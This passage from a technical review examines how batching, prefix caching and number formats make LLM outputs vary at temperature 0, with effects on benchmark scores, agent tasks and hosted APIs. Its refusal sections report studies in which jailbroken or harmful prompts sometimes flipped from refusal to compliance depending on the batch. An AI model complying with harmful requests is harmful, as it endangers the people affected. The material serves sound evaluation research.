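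A third token could also become the top token, but it starts further behind. Wu and Xu prove that the top token cannot change if the largest logit shift across the whole vocabulary minus the smallest is less than $g$, counting downward shifts as negative. The top token therefore stays the same whenever every logit moves by less than $g/2$.

Yuan and colleagues print an example from two BF16 runs that had produced the same text up to that point.

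| Token | Probability in the first run | Probability in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap calculated from the printed probabilities was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and almost exactly zero in the second. That change of about 0.125 is one BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32.

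The other rows fit the same explanation. Lowering the logit of "know" by 0.125 and leaving every other logit unchanged turns the first column into the second to within 0.02 percentage points. One rounding step in one number would be enough to produce this flip. This is calculated from the printed figures, since Yuan and colleagues don't list the logits. They varied the type and number of GPUs as well as the batch size, so the hardware may have differed between these two runs.

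Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured such steps directly. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on existing text, once with each sequence alone and once in a batch of 32, and recorded which token it ranked first at each of 32,640 positions. In BF16, the smallest nonzero change in the gap was 0.0625, which is one step for logits between 8 and 16. About half of the changes were exactly zero, because the underlying error was too small to reach the next step, and 99.9 per cent were no larger than six steps. In FP16, both the steps and the changes were eight times smaller.

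The top token flipped at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Running the sequences alone a second time produced no flips in any format. The FP32 run was still not batch-invariant, because the gaps between the top two tokens changed. However, 99.9 per cent of those changes were at most 0.000055, and none was large enough to close the gap.

Larger batches did not produce larger shifts. The typical change in the gap varied by only 3 per cent across batch sizes from 2 to 64, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics. Increasing the batch size changes how the numbers are added, but does not make the errors larger.

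Because the shifts are small, flips occur where the top two tokens are nearly tied. In another FP16 run by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 flips were among the 4.3 per cent of positions with a gap below 0.05. In Wu and Xu's comparisons of FP16 and BF16 with FP32, every changed token came from one of the 39 questions with a gap below 0.25. The median gap was 2.31.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) looked at which token replaces the original in a flip. In four Llama and Qwen models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates, and in at least 94 per cent of cases it was among the top two. But in a fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 10 per cent of flips involved a token ranked below 50th. A shift of a few tenths would hardly lift such a token to first place, so near ties probably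 don't explain all of that model's flips.

### Sampling with a fixed seed

Fixing the seed does not remove the dependence on the gap. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang makes sampling repeatable. It uses the seed to generate a random number $G_i$ for each token, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the token's logit. With a temperature $T$, the engine outputs the token with the largest value of

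$$\frac{z_i}{T} + G_i.$$

Over many seeds, this rule picks each token as often as its softmax probability requires. For one seed the random numbers are constants, and the rule amounts to greedy decoding on altered scores. The flip condition therefore applies again, with the gap

$$\frac{z_a - z_b}{T} + G_a - G_b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now the two tokens with the highest altered scores. The random numbers can bring two tokens with very different logits close together, or separate two that were nearly tied. A position that is safe under greedy decoding can therefore flip with one seed and stay the same with another.

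Wu and Xu's data allow an estimate of how often this happens. They computed the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens) between the probabilities in a batch of 1 and a batch of 50. It averaged 0.011, so at least 1.1 per cent of the first tokens would differ at temperature 1, averaged over seeds, however the two runs shared random numbers. The greedy token changed on 1.0 per cent of the same questions, so sampling with a fixed seed would be no more stable than greedy decoding. The 1.1 per cent is calculated, since Wu and Xu did not run seeded sampling in both batches and count the differences.

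The step that samples a token can also depend on the other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues tested seeded sampling in SGLang's deterministic mode, after its log probabilities had passed all their batch tests. The output was stable when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. It changed in all 20 test conditions in which one other request used greedy decoding or top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. Because the greedy tests had shown no change in the model's arithmetic, the cause is probably the step that picks the token.

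### From one flip to a different text

The chance that a whole text stays the same depends on the rate of flips per token. Chu and colleagues measured this rate for five models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks. They compared requests in batches of various sizes with a reference run, and counted tokens only up to the first difference, because after that the model is continuing a different text. The rates ranged from 0.32 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics to 1.27 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on programming. The reference run used batch-invariant kernels, so these rates include the effects of changing both the kernels and the batch.

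If each token flips with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that two runs agree on all of the first $n$ tokens is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

At a flip rate of $q$ per token, the first flip comes after $1/q$ tokens on average, or 200 tokens at 0.5 per cent, so even a small rate changes most long texts.

| Flip rate per token | Same after 100 tokens | Same after 512 tokens | Same after 1,000 tokens |
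|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1.3% | 27% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

The formula assumes that the flip rate stays constant along the text. It would underestimate later flips if rounding errors built up in the KV cache from token to token. Chu and colleagues checked for this by comparing the cached keys and values with those of the reference run. The deviation did not measurably grow before the first flip. It then jumped, by a factor of 41 for the keys in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, because the cache now held a different token.

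A more serious problem is that near ties are unevenly distributed among prompts, so an average flip rate can make a set of texts look less stable than it is. Suppose half of all prompts never flip and the other half flip at 1 per cent of tokens. The average rate is 0.5 per cent, and the formula predicts that 8 per cent of texts will be unchanged after 500 tokens. About 50 per cent will be, nearly all of them from the stable half.

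Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again under a realistic load of six requests per second, generating 512 tokens for each. The two outputs for a request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched to the end. This is more stable than a uniform 0.5 per cent chance of divergence at each token would suggest, since half the texts would then have diverged by about token 138.

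Once a text had diverged, it seldom matched again. For most requests, almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second. However, this comparison goes position by position. If one run inserts an extra word and then continues with the same sentence, every later token is one place off and nearly all count as different. The measure therefore doesn't show whether the texts differed in meaning.

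Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and generated 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 completions. The completions then diverged at the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". If every token had had a 0.5 per cent chance of flipping, about 40 per cent of the texts would have diverged before that point. Evidently, one token was much more probable than the others at every position up to the birthplace, and the probabilities were closer at some later positions. When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is the evidence that batching had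 caused the differences.

A larger batch is not necessarily more likely to change a text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt in vLLM under five conditions: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of the same prompt, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different text, starting at token 58. We can't tell from the texts alone whether the batches of 32 and 128 used the same order of additions as the single request or shifted the probabilities too little to change a token. One prompt is also too few to estimate how often such changes occur.

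### A changed text at batch size one

The same request can get a different answer even when it runs alone. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows this with prefix caching, in which a server keeps the KV cache of earlier requests and reuses it when a new request begins with the same tokens. Prefix caching suits AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and resend the whole conversation at each step.

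The experiment used 80 multi-step tasks that required a model to call software tools. It covered ten combinations of model, number format and serving engine, eight of them in llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, and two in vLLM. Requests ran one at a time, in a fixed order and at temperature 0. With prefix caching off, a second run of the tasks reproduced the first exactly, including the log probabilities of all 277,280 tokens.

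Turning caching on changed the course of 36 to 91 per cent of the tasks, depending on the combination. For the two BF16 models in vLLM, the shares were 54 and 63 per cent. The first difference usually came within the first four of about ten requests. One changed token can have large effects in an agent's task, because it may alter a tool call and therefore everything the model reads next.

The cause is again probably the shape of the computation, although the study did not trace individual kernels to confirm this. Without caching, the engine processes the entire conversation in one large prefill at every step. With caching, it processes only the new part and reads the rest from memory, including keys and values that it computed one token at a time while generating earlier answers. The number of tokens in each pass therefore differs, even though there is only one request. Xin and colleagues'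 definition of batch invariance covers this case because it counts the cached share of a prompt as part of the batch state.

The experiment also shows how the flip rate depends on the gap. The counts for Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights in llama.cpp were as follows.

| Gap between the top two logits, caching off | Positions | Flips with caching on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
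| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

That makes 65 flips in 9,045 positions, or 0.7 per cent. This rate is within the range that Chu and colleagues measured for batching, yet the flips changed 65 of the 80 tasks.

Storing the weights in fewer bits made the changes more frequent. In repeated tests with different task orders, caching changed an average of 37 per cent of tasks with 16-bit weights and 83 per cent with 4-bit weights. Gaps below 0.1 were about equally common at both precisions, at about 0.6 per cent of tokens, but the typical change in the gap rose from 0.028 with 16 bits to 0.16 with 4 bits.

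A further test showed that most of this increase came from the kernels that handle 4-bit weights. When the experimenters converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which left their values almost unchanged, and ran them through the 16-bit kernels, the share of changed tasks fell to 33 per cent. In llama.cpp, the kernels for compressed weights also round the data passing through the model to 8 bits, and the engine uses one kernel for up to eight tokens and another for more. The test did not separate the effect of the rounding from that of the change in kernel.

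With caching on, an answer can also depend on what the server processed earlier. llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations and is on by default. When the experimenters ran the 80 tasks twice in a row with both caches on, 31 tasks took a different course the second time. With the second cache off, only the first task of the run did. It had started from an empty cache the first time and from leftover data the second time. In separate tests that restored the same cache contents before each measurement, the cached answers repeated exactly.

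## Experiments on test scores and refusals

We can't tell from token flips how often other requests change a score or a refusal. For example, a flip that replaces "the" with "that" may leave the answer to a mathematics problem unchanged. Researchers have therefore measured changes in scores and refusals separately from token flips.

### A nine-point spread on thirty problems

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two of the models were reasoning models, versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The other two were ordinary chat models with a limit of 2,048 tokens. All four ran in vLLM with greedy decoding. The researchers repeated every test in twelve configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), GPU count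 (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the twelve configurations for two of the test sets. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
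| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points cannot be attributed to batch size alone, because the type and number of GPUs also varied. The test also has only 30 AIME problems, each worth 3.33 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each problem correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.13 points.

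The comparison with coin tosses is reasonable because, in BF16, each configuration effectively made a new attempt at every problem. This model's texts diverged on all 30 problems, after 46 tokens on average, and the lengths of its solutions to the same problem typically varied by thousands of tokens. In FP32, one of the remedies discussed later, the text of every AIME solution was the same in all twelve configurations.

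The chat models' scores varied less, partly because these models fail most AIME problems however floating-point results are rounded. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves about 11 per cent of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 4 per cent.

An appendix lists the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on A100 GPUs, which let us look at batch size alone. The scores correspond to the following numbers of solved AIME problems.

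| Number format and GPUs | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, two A100s | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| BF16, four A100s | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| FP32, two or four A100s | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Within each BF16 row, only the batch size changes, and the score varies by three problems, or 10 points. The standard deviations are 5.8 and 5.1 points. On L40S GPUs, they were 3.3 points with two GPUs and 13.5 with four. Batch size alone can therefore change a score on this test by several points, but each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so the differences between them mean little. Changing the GPUs at a fixed batch size had a similar effect, with standard deviations of 7.2 to 12.6 points.

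Depending on the batch size, the same model solved between 429 and 435 MATH500 problems on two A100s, and between 427 and 443 on four. The largest difference, 16 problems, is far more than on AIME but is only 3.2 percentage points.

*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary decoding with a method that verifies several proposed tokens in one pass, which changes the shape of the computation much as a larger batch would. In BF16, the two methods differed on at most seven problems in any test, and their scores were within 3 points of each other. With batch-invariant kernels, they gave identical outputs on every problem.

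### Many changed texts, few changed answers

Xin and colleagues varied only the load and used a much larger test, the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set. They sent the problems to SGLang with its standard settings, first 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. Both models ran on four H100 GPUs with greedy decoding. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

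| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed with load | 790 problems (60%) | 484 problems (37%) |
| Final answer changed with load | 33 problems (2.5%) | 16 problems (1.2%) |
| Correct, 8 at a time | 1,236 (93.71%) | 1,249 (94.69%) |
| Correct, 64 at a time | 1,239 (93.93%) | 1,252 (94.92%) |
| Correct, all at once | 1,240 (94.01%) | 1,248 (94.62%) |

The answer changed in only about one in 24 of the Qwen model's changed texts, and one in 30 of Llama's. The number of problems answered correctly changed by no more than four. In SGLang's deterministic mode, neither model's text changed on any problem.

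The contrast with AIME probably has more to do with the problems than with the floating-point arithmetic. These models can solve nearly all of GSM8K, and a solution that takes different steps usually reaches the same answer. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved fewer than half of the AIME problems in most configurations, so on many of them a new attempt could either succeed or fail.

### Why an average can hide the flips

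Suppose that, between two loads, $b$ answers change from wrong to right and $c$ change from right to wrong. The number of correct answers changes by $b - c$, while the number of flips is $b + c$. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the change in the score of a test with $N$ problems has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}.$$

That is 0.4 percentage points for 33 flips in 1,319 problems, and 10.5 points for 10 flips in 30 problems. The GSM8K figure is somewhat high because the 33 changed answers cover all three loads and may include some that changed from one wrong number to another.

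A stable average is therefore weak evidence that individual answers are stable. This matters to anyone who needs more than the average, such as a developer checking whether a new release has broken a particular case. The answer in that case may have changed because of the load rather than the release.

To find out whether a change of condition really helps or hurts, a researcher should compare the two conditions problem by problem. McNemar's test does this. It ignores all the problems on which the conditions agree, and asks how surprising the split of the remaining ones would be if each were a fair coin toss. If $m$ is the smaller of $b$ and $c$, and the two differ, the exact p-value is

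$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

Xin and colleagues used the test to compare their own batch-invariant system, Detent, with SGLang's deterministic mode, but did not use it to compare loads. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, at the two higher loads, Detent solved 1,242 problems and the deterministic mode solved 1,235, with a p-value of 0.14. The totals and the p-value together imply that Detent alone solved 12 problems and the deterministic mode alone solved 5. Seventeen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in seven, so the difference may well be due to chance.

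The standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points because the two systems answered the same problems and disagreed on only 17. It would have been about 0.9 if they had answered separate sets of problems, so with pairing the same test can detect a difference about a third as large.

McNemar's test can't show that a condition has no effect on individual answers. If 400 answers changed from wrong to right and 400 from right to wrong, the test would find no difference. A report on batching needs the number of flips as well as the p-value.

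### Four studies of refusals

Safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a single response flipping between refusal and compliance can matter even if the average refusal rate doesn't change. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of whether batching changes refusals under greedy decoding.

The initial study covered 31,410 scored responses from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, under conditions that included batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts were harmful instructions, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and questions that probe for social bias. The models also answered capability questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, as a control to show whether batching affects safety answers more than others. Under automatic scoring, the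 label changed in 0.51 per cent of the safety cases and 0.14 per cent of the capability cases.

One reviewer read 63 of the candidate safety changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, for instance where a model had refused in different words. The correction lowers the estimated rate of safety changes, which had been more than three times the capability rate, to about 0.16 per cent. That is close to the capability rate, for which Kadadekar gives no corrected figure. Nobody repeated the review, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed.

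A larger study with 15 models and 127,224 records found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels; they changed 0.94 times as often. Flip rates on safety prompts varied widely between models, from 0 to 2.39 per cent. The type of safety training did not detectably explain these differences, though 15 models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all (correlation 0.909). Part of this correlation is expected, because a label normally changes only if the text does. The measure is still useful because an operator can count changed texts without a scorer.

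In the 15-model study, 159 responses changed from compliance to refusal, while 81 changed in the more worrying direction, from refusal to compliance.

In the composition study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at 8, varied the kinds of requests that ran alongside the tested prompt, and found no overall effect across 14,250 records. However, the study could only have detected a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, which is about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the initial study. Kadadekar also confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 per cent of cases. The result therefore rules out little more than a large effect. Cankaya found that the identity of the neighbouring requests' tokens never changed the tested request's numbers, which is a better reason to doubt that their subject matter has an effect.

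In this study, 28 of the 31 flips between refusal and compliance went towards compliance, the opposite of the pattern across 15 models. The imbalance is large, but the flips come from three conditions, and if the same prompts flipped in more than one, there were fewer than 31 independent events. Kadadekar recommends monitoring the pattern but does not think it justifies routing requests by their content.

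The last study tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases whose labels had seemed to change in the initial study. It ran them on an H100 GPU, with and without vLLM's batch-invariant setting.

| Setting | Cases | Changed labels | Changed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant vLLM | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The fall from 25 changed texts to none is strong evidence that batch-dependent kernels caused these changes, and this evidence does not depend on a scorer. The 22 changed labels do not show how common such changes are, because the study selected cases that had changed before. The effect of this selection is visible in the results. Of the 25 changed texts, 22 also had a changed label, whereas on GSM8K only about 4 per cent of the Qwen model's changed texts had a changed answer. Even among the selected cases, more than half kept their label when standard vLLM ran them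 again.

All of this evidence on refusals under controlled batching comes from fairly small models, and the kernel test used three models with at most 3 billion parameters each. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models or about sampling, and advises operators to test refusals with the exact model, batch setting and kernels they will use.

### Refusals that change at temperature 0

A study of sampling found much higher rates. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label varied across the five seeds.

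| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so the changes in the middle column must come from the engine or the judge, and both contributed. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4 per cent of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6 per cent. The judge gave mixed labels to 9 of Qwen 2.5's 154 sets of identical responses.

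The rates are higher than Kadadekar's partly because of how they are counted. Five runs give more chances for a difference than two, and a scale with three labels has an extra boundary where a response's label can change. Many of the prompts were also borderline. For Llama, 89 per cent of the 112 requests that seemed to involve copyright were unstable across all seeds and temperatures, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

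Larsen suspects that batching in vLLM caused the changes in the text. This fits the evidence from other experiments, but the study did not vary the batch. Larsen suggests using PyTorch's deterministic settings and a deterministic judge to separate the engine's effect from the judge's. Those settings would probably not be enough because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, they make kernels deterministic but not batch-invariant. A batch-invariant engine would separate the two effects more cleanly.

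### Fix the bits, or sample and report error bars?

To get trustworthy scores, an evaluator can either make the engine batch-invariant, so that a repeated test gives the same outputs, or accept some variation, run each problem many times, and report the average with an error bar. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* takes the second approach and treats hardware nondeterminism as one of several sources of variation, alongside sampling and the evaluation procedure. Yuan and colleagues also recommend repeated sampling for anyone with enough computing power, and FP32 for those who can do only one greedy run.

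The statistical case for sampling rests on a distinction that Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, draws between two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. Data noise arises because a test contains only some of the questions it might have contained. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the mark for question $x$ on a try with random influences $\epsilon$, the total variance is

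$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big],$$

where the first term is the data noise and the second the prediction noise.

Changes caused by batching are part of the prediction noise. A batch-invariant engine removes them, and greedy decoding or a fixed seed removes the rest of the prediction noise, but the data noise remains. For example, if one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly every time and another answers 52 correctly every time, their order could easily reverse on another 100 questions.

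Wang argues that fixing the seed is also a brittle way to reduce prediction noise, because it works only for exactly the same model. After a little more training, the same seed leads to different texts. Averaging over many tries avoids this problem and can make much smaller differences between models detectable. If two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test, their scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many tries per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

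Averaging more tries also reduced the variation in AIME scores. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, the BF16 score of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across six configurations of 1.7 points with 16 tries per problem and 0.4 points with 64. The FP32 standard deviation with 64 tries was 0.7 points, so the number format no longer made a visible difference.

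Those tests also show that a score can be repeatable without being representative. In FP32, greedy decoding solved 13 of 30 problems (43 per cent) in every configuration, while the same model averaged about 54 per cent with sampling. The greedy score is therefore a poor guide for someone who plans to use the model with sampling.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic inference should not be the normal goal. A language model defines a probability distribution over texts, the paper argues, and evaluating one fixed output per prompt hides the rest of the distribution. It reports that such tests miss failures that appear when a prompt is reworded, and that methods that combine several lines of reasoning get worse when sampling is switched off. Its most serious claim is that a single deterministic run underestimates safety risks, because rare dangerous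 outputs appear only in repeated tests.

The arithmetic supports them on rare outputs. If a model complies with a harmful request in 1 per cent of samples, greedy decoding will probably show a refusal every time. Drawing about 300 samples gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Larsen's results support them in part. Labels varied much more at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, so a greedy test would have missed much of the variation and concealed which prompts could fail. But greedy decoding did not make the models look safer on average. The average rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 per cent, perhaps because some of the responses were less coherent.

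The objection is a good one against testing with a single greedy output, but much weaker against batch invariance, which requires neither greedy decoding nor a single sample. According to SGLang's *deterministic inference* page, a user can send the same prompt with different seeds to get different responses, then replay any of them by reusing its seed. An evaluator can draw 300 samples this way, find the one in which the model complied, and reproduce it exactly. Xin and colleagues tested such replays with Detent at temperature 1, and all 512 sampled solutions were bit-for-bit identical in other batches. In SGLang's own deterministic mode, the failures with mixed sampling settings described earlier still limit such replays.

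Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental rounding, and they accept that bitwise-identical outputs are valuable for debugging and audits. But they would prioritize a stable distribution of outputs, where the variation comes from the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise. Batch-invariant kernels also help with that goal, because they stop server load from changing the probabilities.

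Accidental variation from batching also cannot replace sampling. Suppose the first token of a model's answer is either one that begins a refusal, with probability 90 per cent, or one that begins compliance, with probability 10 per cent. The two tokens' logits then differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, far more than the average largest shift of 0.28 in Wu and Xu's batching test. A greedy test would therefore almost certainly produce the refusal at every load, while sampling would produce compliance about once in ten tries.

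For average scores, repeated sampling with paired comparisons helps most, and batch invariance adds little once there are enough samples. But bit-for-bit reproducibility matters when studying one particular output. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) considers replays meant to find out what caused an AI agent's decision. If the engine is not batch-invariant, a replay may differ even when nothing was changed on purpose. The paper's rule is to measure how much unchanged replays differ and report no effect smaller than that.

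That baseline needs more than one measurement. In the small test from *Inference for Reasoning Models* described earlier, one of several batch sizes changed Qwen3-8B's answer to a prompt. When the experimenters repeated the comparison under stricter conditions, the model gave the same text in every batch.

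## Observations of hosted services, and recomputing what they served

Customers of a commercial service can't choose the batch their request joins. They can send the same request many times and see whether the replies differ, but they can't determine why from the replies alone. An auditor needs records from the operator to check what a server computed.

### Repeated calls at temperature 0

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic study, tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running every test ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are now old. The table shows the share of questions on which all ten runs agreed, for prompts that included a few solved examples.

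| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same text | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same answer | GPT-4o, same text | GPT-4o, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 96.4% | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Humorous edits of names | 5.6% | 66.0% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 76.6% | 91.1% | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o answered 44 of the 100 mathematics questions correctly in every run and another 44 correctly in only some runs. For 6 more, it gave different wrong answers across runs. Across models and tasks, runs agreed less when outputs were longer, as expected if each token has some chance of changing between runs.

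The accuracy of actual runs in the study differed by up to 15 points. The gap of up to 70 per cent in its abstract is between the best and worst possible performance, both calculated by combining ten runs. The best case counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst case only if all ten did. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, the best case was 75 per cent and the worst was 3 per cent.

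Atil and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without serving optimizations, and its outputs no longer varied. The hosted copy had not given the same reply in all ten runs to any mathematics question. The model therefore does not vary by itself. But moving it to local GPUs removed shared batches, caching and the provider's choice of hardware together, and the researchers write that they can only speculate about the cause. They also found GPT-3.5 more stable after fine-tuning, perhaps because no other customer shares a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may equally have widened the gaps between the top tokens, which would also make the outputs more stable.

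Newer models' outputs still vary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports a test with ten calls per prompt at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also depended on the prompt.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that hosted services do not guarantee determinism and quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic". It attributes the variation to batching "rather than floating-point non-associativity". These are not competing explanations, since changing the batch size alters a sum's rounding only because floating-point addition is not associative.

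OpenAI accepts a seed and returns a fingerprint of the system that served each reply. According to the tianpan.co blog post *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026), OpenAI stops claiming reproducibility once the fingerprint changes. The post advises developers to record the fingerprint and never to compare test scores obtained under different fingerprints. This is sensible, but two requests with the same fingerprint may still have run at different batch sizes, because batch size can change at every step.

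### Tracking log probabilities from outside

Log probabilities reveal more than text because they can shift without changing the chosen token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, requesting one output token each time. The log probabilities of the candidate tokens fluctuated around stable averages.

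The researchers used these averages to look for lasting changes. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in one set of replies and $\bar b_i$ its average in another, the distance between the sets is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear in the replies. Averaging removes much of the fluctuation between calls. In laboratory tests on open models, with other traffic mixed into the batches, the method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

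Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed.

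Ordinary changes in load probably don't explain these jumps. An $S$ above 1 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a typical factor of 2.7 or more, whereas in Wu and Xu's controlled test, batching moved even the most affected logit by only 0.28 on average. Each window also covers a full day, so daily traffic patterns should affect both windows alike. However, the strict threshold must miss smaller changes, so the absence of flagged changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints does not prove that nothing changed there.

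They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Why outside observation can't isolate batching

A user can't see the batch size, the type of GPU, the software version, the server that handled the request or the exact weights, and all of these can change between two calls. Chauvin and colleagues state that their method can't distinguish a model update from an infrastructure change.

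Faults can also look like ordinary variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled. Users got errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, and the bug went undetected for weeks.

Even someone who has the model's weights may be unable to identify the batch size. In one of Cankaya's tests, an A100 GPU ran the decode steps at one batch size and an H100 replayed them at another. The log probabilities differed 1.03 times as much as when both GPUs used the same batch size, so the effect of the batch size mismatch was too small to distinguish from the hardware difference. Replaying with a different attention implementation produced 5 times the difference from hardware alone, and a different 4-bit weight format produced 21 times.

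*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes describing the combined variation with one number, the background temperature, which is the effective sampling temperature of a system whose nominal temperature is 0. At a true temperature of 0.05, for example, a sampler choosing between two tokens would pick the one with the lower logit about 12 per cent of the time if their logits were 0.1 apart, but only about once in 22,000 tries if they were 0.5 apart. Background temperature can help users compare services, but it measures the size of the variation, not its source. Two services could have the same background temperature, one because its batches change and the other because it uses several types of GPU.

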